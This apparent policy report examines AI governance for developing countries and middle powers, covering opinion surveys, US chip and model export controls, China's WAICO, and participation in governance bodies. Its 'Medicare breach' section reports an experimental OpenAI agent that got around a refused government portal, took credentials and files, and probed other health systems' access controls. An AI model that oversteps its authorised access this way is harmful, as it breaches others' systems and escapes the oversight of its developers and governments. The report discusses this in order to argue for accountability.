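| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | 6 | Over 12,000 | IRTAFAX |

A large sample doesn't help much if it leaves out the same kind of people everywhere. In 2025, Pew interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Many other pollsters work online. For a survey paid for by Google, Ipsos (2026) questioned about 1,000 adults per country, including in India and Nigeria. It used online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they are visiting other websites, so people without internet access could not take part.

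Online samples in poor countries therefore tend to include too many urban and educated people. The effect is visible in surveys of how familiar people are with AI. Pew found that 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. But Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies claimed more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. UNDP's results are closer to Pew's. In the less developed countries it surveyed, 14.4% of people had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, compared with 23.6% in a more developed group that includes China.

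Some of this difference may come from what people mean by AI literacy, and overconfident people can overstate their own. But the Melbourne study probably reached an unusually well-connected part of the population in emerging economies, because otherwise it is hard to explain how these countries could be ahead on training and so far behind on awareness. Emerging economies remained more trusting after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment can't account for the views of people who weren't online to be surveyed.

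Leaving these people out probably makes developing countries look more hopeful about AI than they are, since the World Risk Poll found that people with lower incomes were warier of it. Southeast Asia may be an example. It is the most optimistic region in Stanford HAI's summary of recent surveys, but Roupakia's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* points out that only 36% of men and 30% of women there expected AI mostly to help in the World Risk Poll, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide. Opinion may also have shifted after ChatGPT came out, so sampling may explain only part of the difference.

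#### Words and lists

Translation can change a survey question without anyone noticing, so some of the difference between countries that answer in different languages may come from the translation. Spanish, for example, has no perfect equivalent of "AI safety". The way a survey describes AI may also affect the answers. The 2019 World Risk Poll described it as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions". Someone who hears "robots" may picture a factory or a film, while someone who hears "AI" in 2026 is more likely to picture a chatbot.

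The answers a survey offers also affect which risks seem to matter. If the only options are job losses, fraud and privacy, nobody can choose biological weapons. Some people will choose extinction if it is listed, even if they had never thought about it before. Open questions avoid this problem, but people tend to answer them with risks that have been in the news. A fair ranking would need the same list in every country, covering both severe and everyday risks, and preferably an open question first.

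Opinion is also difficult to track over time. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* points to a lack of long-running data and calls for governments and research institutions to fund standard surveys. Even Ipsos, which repeats its AI Monitor every year, has changed the list of countries it surveys.

### What specialists think

Surveys of AI experts are even less informative about developing countries than surveys of the public. In May 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI ran a "pulse check" of 348 experts in 68 countries. Around seven in ten were concerned that harms from AI would become more serious or widespread within 18 months. The survey averaged about five experts per country, too few to show what specialists in any one country think. The UN also invited people it already knew about, so the answers may not represent the views of other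 experts.

In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, an American research project, surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so wording affects even specialists' answers. Researchers who publish at these conferences work mostly in rich countries and China, so a survey of them would include few people from Africa or Latin America.

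An earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2016, did compare regions. Researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. These forecasts concern timing, and someone can expect such machines soon without thinking them dangerous. The Asian figure also reflects the views of Chinese researchers more than those of Bangladeshi ones.

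No comparable survey of African, Indian or Latin American specialists seems to exist. The African agenda for AI safety is not a substitute, because it was written by people who were already concerned about the subject. The consultations before the Global Dialogue were broader, but the groups that put safety first could define it themselves, and organisations that send submissions to the UN are not a sample of experts.

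### Is severe risk a rich-country worry?

General pessimism about AI seems to be more common in rich countries than in middle-income ones. Pew and Public First both found this, and online sampling probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because Pew used face-to-face interviews. The poorest countries may be different, because the evidence from them, though old, shows much less hope about AI.

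There is no good evidence that people in developing countries are less afraid of severe risks. The few relevant results suggest the opposite for India and Indonesia. People there were more worried than average about a rogue AI program in 2023, and many young people there now call AI's dangers very serious. Neither question was specific enough to prove that Indians and Indonesians fear loss of control more than Germans or Canadians do. Still, Indians keep expressing this worry, which is evidence against the claim that it is foreign to India.

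The critics could still be right about ranking. A Kenyan may be quite worried about loss of control but far more worried about mobile money fraud. A safety agenda that put frontier risks first would then not reflect her priorities. The public surveys don't show whether this is so, because none of them reports how people in both rich and poor countries rank the two kinds of risk. There is also very little on catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

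Pollsters could fill much of this gap at modest cost. Pew already interviewed people at home in Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil in 2025. It could test the claim directly by adding the extinction question that Public First asked in six rich countries, and a list of risks that includes loss of control, fraud and job losses.

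## What do middle powers object to?

Middle powers already have much of what governments in the Global South are asking for. They make up most of the Network, and many have experts on the Safety Report's advisory panel. But they have no say in decisions by American and Chinese companies to train, release, restrict or pause a model. More seats on expert bodies would do little for Australia, which is already in the Network and has a nominee on the panel, though they would help Togo, which is not in the Network and has no nominee.

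In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined what middle powers have put into law, using a definition broad enough to include Kenya and Nigeria. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, so a country with a capable safety institute may still be unable to stop a model's release.

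### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model went to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the model gained access anyway. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

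The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI did this by e-mailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report vulnerabilities. Services Australia alerted the country's cyber intelligence agency five days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

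OpenAI probably had a chance to tell the government before its e-mail arrived. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier.

#### What was Australia owed?

No rule entitled Australia to be told of the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had been looking for "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Australia's seat in the Network didn't help, because the Network places no duties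 on companies. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

Australia also depended on OpenAI for much of what it knew about the breach. Its AI Safety Institute has no statutory powers, so it couldn't compel the company to hand over the model or its logs. When the breach became public, Marles said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's system, and had tried and failed to get around access controls at a national health institute. An agreement to test models before release might not have helped, because OpenAI never planned to release this one.

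The remedy was mostly an apology. Australian law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says an AI agent can't legally have either. The prosecutor would have to attribute them to OpenAI, which would be very difficult if the company did not direct or foresee the agent's actions. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but nobody has tested this in court. The federal police said they had neither received a formal report of a crime nor opened an investigation.

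Parliament could at least question OpenAI. Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, and Kwon said it had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

#### A gap in Australia's own law

Australia was partly responsible for having no rule. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the government had abandoned its own proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The government had also been warned that its measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents were inadequate, by 80% of experts in a survey that the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Campaigners may choose experts who share their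 worries, but this worry came true within a year.

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents "rapidly". The government will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The bill is due in 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report.

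These laws would give Australia notice and perhaps a remedy. A regulator in Canberra would find it much harder to decide how OpenAI trains a model in the United States, or whether a model in training may use the internet. This is one reason the government wants companies to train models in Australia, where it expects to have more "access and influence".

### Access that Washington can withdraw

Middle powers can also lose access to a model overnight. In June 2026 Anthropic had two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 was available to a limited group, with some of those safeguards removed. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

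On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

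Americans lost access too, but some kept an earlier version or got the model back sooner. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week after the order, the American companies Cisco and Dragos could still use a preview version of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not. On 26 June Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. An unnamed source in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) put their number at more than 100.

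Britain may also have lost some of its access. A column in The National, *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), claims that Anthropic refused for the first time that summer to give the British institute access to its latest model. The column doesn't name the model or give a source, so this is weak evidence.

There are good reasons to restrict a model that can find ways to break into computers, because each additional user could leak or misuse it. Foreigners may also benefit when American firms use it to fix widely used software, but they would get less help with software that only their own hospitals or tax offices run. The order also applied equally to Russians and to allies such as Canadians and Britons.

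With the order, a government also used a power that many safety advocates want governments to have. It saw a danger and halted a model within hours. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a fair and transparent legal process. Middle powers don't have this power over American models. At a closed meeting in Ottawa a few days later, a policy adviser said that if Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

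### What have middle powers done about it?

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to work together against coercion by great powers. The speech led to little action on AI in the following months, according to an adviser at the Ottawa meeting, and in June Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. By September he was calling for a "technology stability board", modelled on the international body that monitors the financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that Solomon had discussed the board with other G7 governments, but that nobody had set it up.

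On 22 September Canada joined a statement by 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland. The signatories wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach dangerous capabilities. The same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

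Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten AI companies signed Macron's Paris Call in November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The call's promises of testing and early warnings are voluntary, so Australia would still have had to rely on OpenAI to keep its word.

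#### Building models or bargaining for them

Other plans are meant to reduce dependence on American models. In September Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, to develop a safer kind of AI (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Canada later announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. Cohere's models may protect Canadian users from another order like the one in June, but they are less capable than frontier models.

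The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says that catching up alone is probably too expensive for any middle power. It proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the cost of research. A group that size could also bargain with the laboratories, for instance by requiring them to report incidents promptly in return for access to its markets.

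So far, governments have mostly bargained alone. Computer Weekly reports that Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026, and that the company has reportedly warned that its planned investments depend on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. If Australia demands too much, Anthropic can put its data centres in another country competing for them.

#### Can they constrain frontier developers at all?

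As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers misjudge what they can achieve. He argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that wants full control over AI development, and that the EU has delayed parts of its AI law and would struggle to enforce it against frontier developers. He thinks middle powers should instead regulate how people use AI within their own borders. The Medicare breach counts against this advice, because the agent broke into the portal during training and evaluation, before anyone in Australia could have used the model. But Leicht's doubts about enforcement also apply to Australia's planned regulator.

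A treaty led by the United States and China might not give other countries much more say over AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human abilities, and that they be the first members of its executive council. States with significant power or leverage over AI might join the council later, but the proposal favours keeping it small so that it can respond quickly. A middle power such as Norway could be safer under this treaty but still have no vote on the council.

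### Do their interests diverge too far?

Middle powers want different things from AI companies. France and Canada have their own developers to promote, while Norway and Australia mostly depend on foreign models. India's technology minister has asked for fair access to computing power. Brazil is drafting AI laws ahead of several G7 members. Singapore has focused on joint testing, often with South Korea.

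They also differ over whom to work with. Solomon wants coalitions of like-minded countries to build "secure, democratic technology", in the words of Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House classes as non-democracies, joined the September statement. Britain did not, although its prime minister promised at the UN to lead work on a global agreement.

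These differences would make it hard to agree on a pause or on how to share a sovereign model. They matter less for incident reporting, which would protect countries with and without their own developers and place only a fairly small burden on those developers. Cohere and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call, which promises early warnings. Australia plans to make reporting mandatory, and Britain is considering it. If they and the EU asked for the same information by the same deadline, companies would find the rule easier to follow and harder to negotiate away in one country.

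There is some reason to suspect that some middle powers mainly want a share of the lead in AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations presents its club partly as a way to make the EU more competitive. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objects to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar". He has a point, but his company would gain customers if governments turned away from American suppliers.

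Middle powers have also left other countries out when they had seats themselves. Schwab and colleagues note that 11 states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, but none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only after governments had adopted the text.

South Africa signed the September statement, and an institution open to all UN members would serve other countries as well as rich ones. A shared reporting rule could do the same if it covered breaches in countries outside the coalition. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia could bring a senior executive to Sydney to answer for one of these incidents, but a ministry in a smaller market might get only an e-mail notifying it of the incident.

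## How do the United States and China compete for the Global South?

China offers developing countries a vote in a new international organisation, training, and models that anyone can download. The United States offers them the most capable chips and models, but they have to buy these, and Washington can refuse to export them. Some governments want both. Kenya and the United States are both members of the Network, and Kenya has also signed the agreement founding China's organisation.

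### China's offer

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. It says that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that AI must stay under human control, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

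A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). A thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan accompanied the proposal. The plan's principles include sovereignty, development, open cooperation, and "safety and controllability" (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, 2026).

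Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). None had formally announced beforehand that it would join, Reuters reported in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Seven more, including Togo, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

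China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it needed two more after China's.

According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article legal analysis of the agreement, WAICO is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, build skills, support open-source AI, and align its members' strategies, rules and technical standards. The work on standards could have the largest effect on governance. If 38 governments adopted a standard that Chinese products already met, Chinese companies could sell to all of them more easily.

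China has no formal veto in WAICO. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, so with 38 members the smallest valid meeting would have 26. Eighteen of those could outvote the other eight, even if China were among the eight. But members may hesitate to overrule the country that proposed the organisation, hosts it and may pay much of its budget. The council can also accept money from companies, so a Chinese developer could help fund a body that works on standards for the developer's own products.

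#### Promises and deliveries

Xi made several promises at the conference that followed the signing. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reports that China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports the same training places and centres.

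If China divided the training places equally among the Group of 77's members, each country would get only seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a ministry with two AI specialists, but much depends on whether the places are in year-long courses or three-day seminars. China made these promises only a few months ago, so it is too early to judge it by what it has delivered.

Chinese companies have delivered more than the government has. They publish open-weight models that they promote as low-priced and installable on customers' own infrastructure, according to Mediafax's *China vrea să conducă lumea în era AI*. At the time of the July conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it calls the largest open-weight model ever built (aicentral, *China Plants The Flag*). Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 AI chips designed to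 work without American semiconductors.

### The American offer

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was adopted in March 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The resolution calls for countries to help close the digital divide, and its title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development.

Under Donald Trump, the United States has presented AI more openly as a race. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for exporting the full American "stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. An executive order that month set up an export programme in which groups of companies propose packages of hardware, cloud services, models and applications. The government can support the packages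 it selects with loans and guarantees.

The programme is a way to sell American products, though buyers may still benefit from it. A hospital in Accra may be better off with a good AI system bought on credit than with a place at a seminar in Shanghai. But buyers get no say in how the American developers test their models or when they withdraw them.

The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, mainly to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Developing countries avoided a formal limit, but their access to chips came to depend more on deals between Washington and individual governments. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation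 Organization* (2026) carries a headline about a relaxation of chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates following its support in the Iran conflict. The headline alone is weak evidence that the two governments made a bargain, but few African governments could offer similar support.

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may erode the lead of the countries that impose them. Huawei's cluster seems to support this argument, although we can't tell from a product launch how well the chips perform or whether Huawei can make enough to export. The paper's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, Chinese companies with an interest in looser controls.

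### What a recipient gets and gives up

| | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight models to download and adapt | The most capable models, mostly through paid access |
| Computing power | Huawei systems | Advanced chips and cloud services, where Washington permits the export |
| Training | 5,000 places over five years (promised) | Not a required part of an export package |
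| Finance | Hopes of investment; WAICO itself relies on dues and contributions | Loans and guarantees for selected packages |
| Votes | A vote in WAICO's council | None through the export programme |
| What the recipient gives up | Annual dues, and perhaps its choice of standards | Control over continued access |

When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026, a ministry running a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines would have lost nothing. But downloading a model secures access only to that version. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could decide to keep its next model private.

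A large open-weight model also requires a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load, or 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can reduce this, and a university in Lusaka could run one of the many smaller models. For the largest, it would probably have to rent computing power from a foreign company, which brings back much of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove.

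Chinese rules also shape Chinese models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot may avoid questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen. A skilled team can retrain an open-weight model to answer such questions, but a school that uses the company's own app can't retrain the model behind it.

Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, makes the strongest claim for China's offer. He draws on Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who distinguishes between giving countries the use of a finished product and building capabilities with them. Xiong says WAICO builds capabilities. Developing countries asked for something close to this at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and it is a fair standard for judging both powers. A MAZU system would meet it if Zambian meteorologists could retrain the system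 on their own rainfall records, but one that only Chinese engineers can maintain would be no better than an American cloud subscription.

PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises Chinese commentary that contrasts an open, inclusive Chinese approach with an American one built on export controls. This overstates the difference, because the United States also has open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which the Network tested in 2024, and the American action plan encourages more of them. Openness also benefits China commercially, since its companies need a way to win customers who would otherwise choose OpenAI or Google.

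### How developing countries have responded

Developing countries supported both powers' resolutions at the UN in 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 the Chinese one, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. China and the United States also backed each other's resolutions. But in the February 2026 vote on the UN Panel, almost every developing country that voted opposed the American position.

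The members of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a joint statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and developing countries to have better access to the technology. Guey and colleagues found that the statement puts as much emphasis on sovereignty and development as China's plans for WAICO do.

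But supporting that statement didn't commit a country to join WAICO. Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia were among the 29 countries that signed in July, and Iran followed two weeks later. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which also belong to BRICS, are not among the 36 signatories named in the two July announcements. India had hosted its own summit in New Delhi five months earlier, and itself wants to speak for the Global South.

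#### Who joined WAICO?

*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*, an article on the car website Supercar Blondie, lists all 29 founders, and its list matches Reuters's counts by region. Twenty-two of the 29 are in the Group of 77, not counting China. The founders also include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, so Xiong is wrong to say that all of them come from the Global South. The signatories of 31 July raise the Group of 77 total to 28, about a fifth of the bloc.

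WAICO reaches countries that the early safety work left out. Of its 29 countries, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Togo, which has no seat in the Network and no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, sent its digital minister to the WAICO signing in July. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives. WAICO is open to any state, whatever its political values, which makes it an obvious attraction for other countries.

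WAICO's membership makes it an odd advocate for fairness. Myanmar, Belarus and Nicaragua are founding members, and by Buchanan and Keohane's standard their governments have little legitimacy to pass on to an international body. One could say the same of some UN members, but the UN includes nearly every country, while no major Western democracy has joined WAICO.

António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence helped China present WAICO as a partner of the UN rather than a rival. The agreement also commits members to align AI governance with the UN process.

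#### Taking from both sides

Governments gave practical reasons for moving closer to China. Mediafax reports that Indonesia hoped joining WAICO would bring investment in its high-tech industries. On the eve of the conference, Xi told Kazakhstan's president that China was ready to share AI technology with his country. Neither reason requires a government to turn away American suppliers.

Kenya has done business with both sides for years. In 2019 it chose Huawei to build a data centre at Konza, its planned technology city. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a data centre running on geothermal power. That announcement should count as delivery only when Kenyans can use the machines. Kenya evidently didn't think that one supplier ruled out the other, and it has taken the same approach to international bodies.

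### Does the contest help safety?

Competition could let buyers ask for safer products. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted a chatbot for rural clinics. It could ask both an American and a Chinese company for test results in Kiswahili, a promise to report serious incidents, and the right to use its own auditor. Each company would know that the other might agree. The Network's joint tests found weaker safeguards in Kiswahili on some kinds of prompt, so the ministry would have good grounds for asking.

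The benefits Indonesia and Kazakhstan had in mind, however, were investment and technology, and governments with little money may give up safety conditions to get a better price. Larger markets also have more bargaining power. Microsoft and Huawei would both regret losing Indonesia, with its 280 million people, but Lesotho probably couldn't gain much from either by threatening to buy from the other. Lesotho might do better within WAICO or the African Union if members agreed to ask every supplier for the same test results.

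The competition could also lead people to judge technical decisions about AI safety by which side the decisions seem to favour. NIST says it wants to counter "authoritarian influence" through the Network, while Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI. If a Kenyan regulator banned a Chinese model because it leaked patients' data, Beijing could accuse the regulator of overstretching national security. Washington could see authoritarian influence if the same regulator adopted a testing standard written in Shanghai.

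Research can encourage this way of thinking too. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored 15 AI governance bodies and documents on how strongly each stressed certain principles, with 1 as the maximum for each principle. They then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's two new bodies 0, the Network −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the center of a second pole in AI governance, based on sovereignty and development instead of rights and safety.

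But the formula counts safety against development regardless of the evidence. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear to lean towards China's pole. Some of the scoring is also debatable. The Bletchley Declaration gets zero for development, although it welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The New Delhi Declaration, which puts development first and which the United States signed, isn't among the 15.

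The two powers' positions are less opposed than the chart suggests. WAICO's agreement lists safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes. In his Shanghai speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI, and The Nation Thailand reports that he wanted risk assessments, early warnings and emergency plans. Zeng and colleagues, in a project co-led by a Chinese scientist and a Cambridge researcher, describe NIST's AI risk management framework and the American role in founding the Network as contributions to global safety.

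The United States no longer fits the role of defender of rights and safety very well. It signed a declaration in New Delhi that mentions neither safety nor human rights. According to the United Nations, the US representative objected to the UN Panel "with sovereignty in mind", a reason that would also fit in a Chinese speech.

Neither side has offered much help with checking its own products. The functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO don't include testing models, and the American export programme exists to promote American models, not to have foreigners inspect them. A country in both camps, such as Kenya, could bring the Network's published test methods to WAICO and propose that members try them on both Chinese and American models. China might refuse, but it would have to explain why to 37 other members.

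### When Washington and Beijing deal with each other

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. At the White House the same month, the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Other governments are not part of the dialogue and did not sign the accord.

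There is a good case that agreements between the United States and China protect everyone. Institutions in the two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025 in the UN Panel's count, so an agreement between them could cover most of the dangerous work. Two governments can also agree faster than 193. Chesterman argues that the design of international institutions cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that a few companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. On that view, an accord with those companies could protect people in Peru more than a treaty that Peru signs but the United States ignores.

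There is also a precedent in the 1963 agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Most countries had no part in the talks, but people everywhere were exposed to less radioactive fallout as a result. The three powers opened the treaty to other states, and more than 100 joined.

The comparison is imperfect because other countries could measure fallout for themselves, but they can't see whether Anthropic or Moonshot has stopped training a model. They would have to trust the two governments or the companies' auditors. A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe also doesn't extend to every harm. Trump and Xi both have reason to prevent an AI system from setting off a military crisis, but less reason to discuss mobile money fraud in Ghana at a summit.

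A deal between the United States and China could leave developing countries worse off in some respects. If the two governments agreed to stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, they might prevent a terrible attack, but developers in Lagos who rely on such models would have had no chance to argue for an exception or for help in return. Less competition between the two powers would also make it harder for buyers to get better terms by playing one off against the other.

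The United States and China could keep the advantages of a small negotiation while giving other countries some protection. They could open any agreement to other states, as the nuclear powers did in 1963, and report on their talks to the Global Dialogue when it meets in New York in May 2027. They could also promise to warn any country affected by an incident. If the channel connects only Washington and Beijing, a country such as Togo would have to discover for itself that an AI agent had broken into its tax office, or rely on someone choosing to tell it.

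## When does participation amount to influence?

Kenya has a seat in the Network, India has hosted a summit and Togo can vote in the UN General Assembly, but a country could do all three and still have very little influence.

The usual way of describing this problem comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, ranked the ways American cities involved poor residents in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes on an eight-rung ladder. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to win residents over or "cure" them. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents may speak but nobody has to act on what they say. Residents share or hold the power to decide only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

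Arnstein's examples of placation included a board with a few hand-picked poor members whom the others could outvote. Adan and colleagues cite a similar idea, the researcher Marie-Therese Png's "paradox of participation" in AI governance, in which countries in the Global South get formal places in a body but no say over its money or priorities.

The ladder doesn't fit a scientific body perfectly. A resident who loses a vote on a new motorway has lost something, but a scientist shouldn't be able to change a finding just by having a vote.

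### Five tests

Influence is easier to judge by checking five things separately: who sets the agenda, who writes the draft, who can block it, who pays for staff and travel, and whether a participant's intervention changed the final text. A changed text is the most direct evidence of influence, but outsiders can rarely see both the earlier draft and who objected to it.

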